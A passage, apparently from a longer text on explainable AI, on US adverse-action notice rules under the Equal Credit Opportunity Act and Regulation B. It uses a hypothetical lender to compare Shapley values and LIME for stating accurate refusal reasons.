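US law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific, principal reasons. A lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

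These rules require less explanation than the European court does, but what the lender says must be accurate. The imaginary lender could tell the refused applicant who meets four conditions which ones they failed, without mentioning that meeting any one of those would have been enough. If there were five equally important reasons, the lender would also have to leave one out or exceed the suggested limit of four reasons.

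Shapley values would work well for this notice. When all combinations are equally likely, each of the five failed conditions gets −20 points and each of the four met conditions gets +13, so the values identify the right reasons. LIME in its original form would give every condition a weight of zero and leave the notice blank.

A lender using a large network usually has no simple rule to check such a list against. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, said that a complex model does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders who use after-the-fact explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on that guidance.

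A proxy can therefore help an American lender write the notice, but high average fidelity would not be a defence if the notice gave the wrong reasons. The lender would need evidence that the listed factors counted against this applicant in the model it actually used. It could get some evidence by changing those factors and running the model again, although a factor can contribute to a refusal even if changing it alone would not reverse the decision. An applicant who meets only three of the nine conditions would still be refused after meeting any one more, so the lender would have to test changes in pairs.
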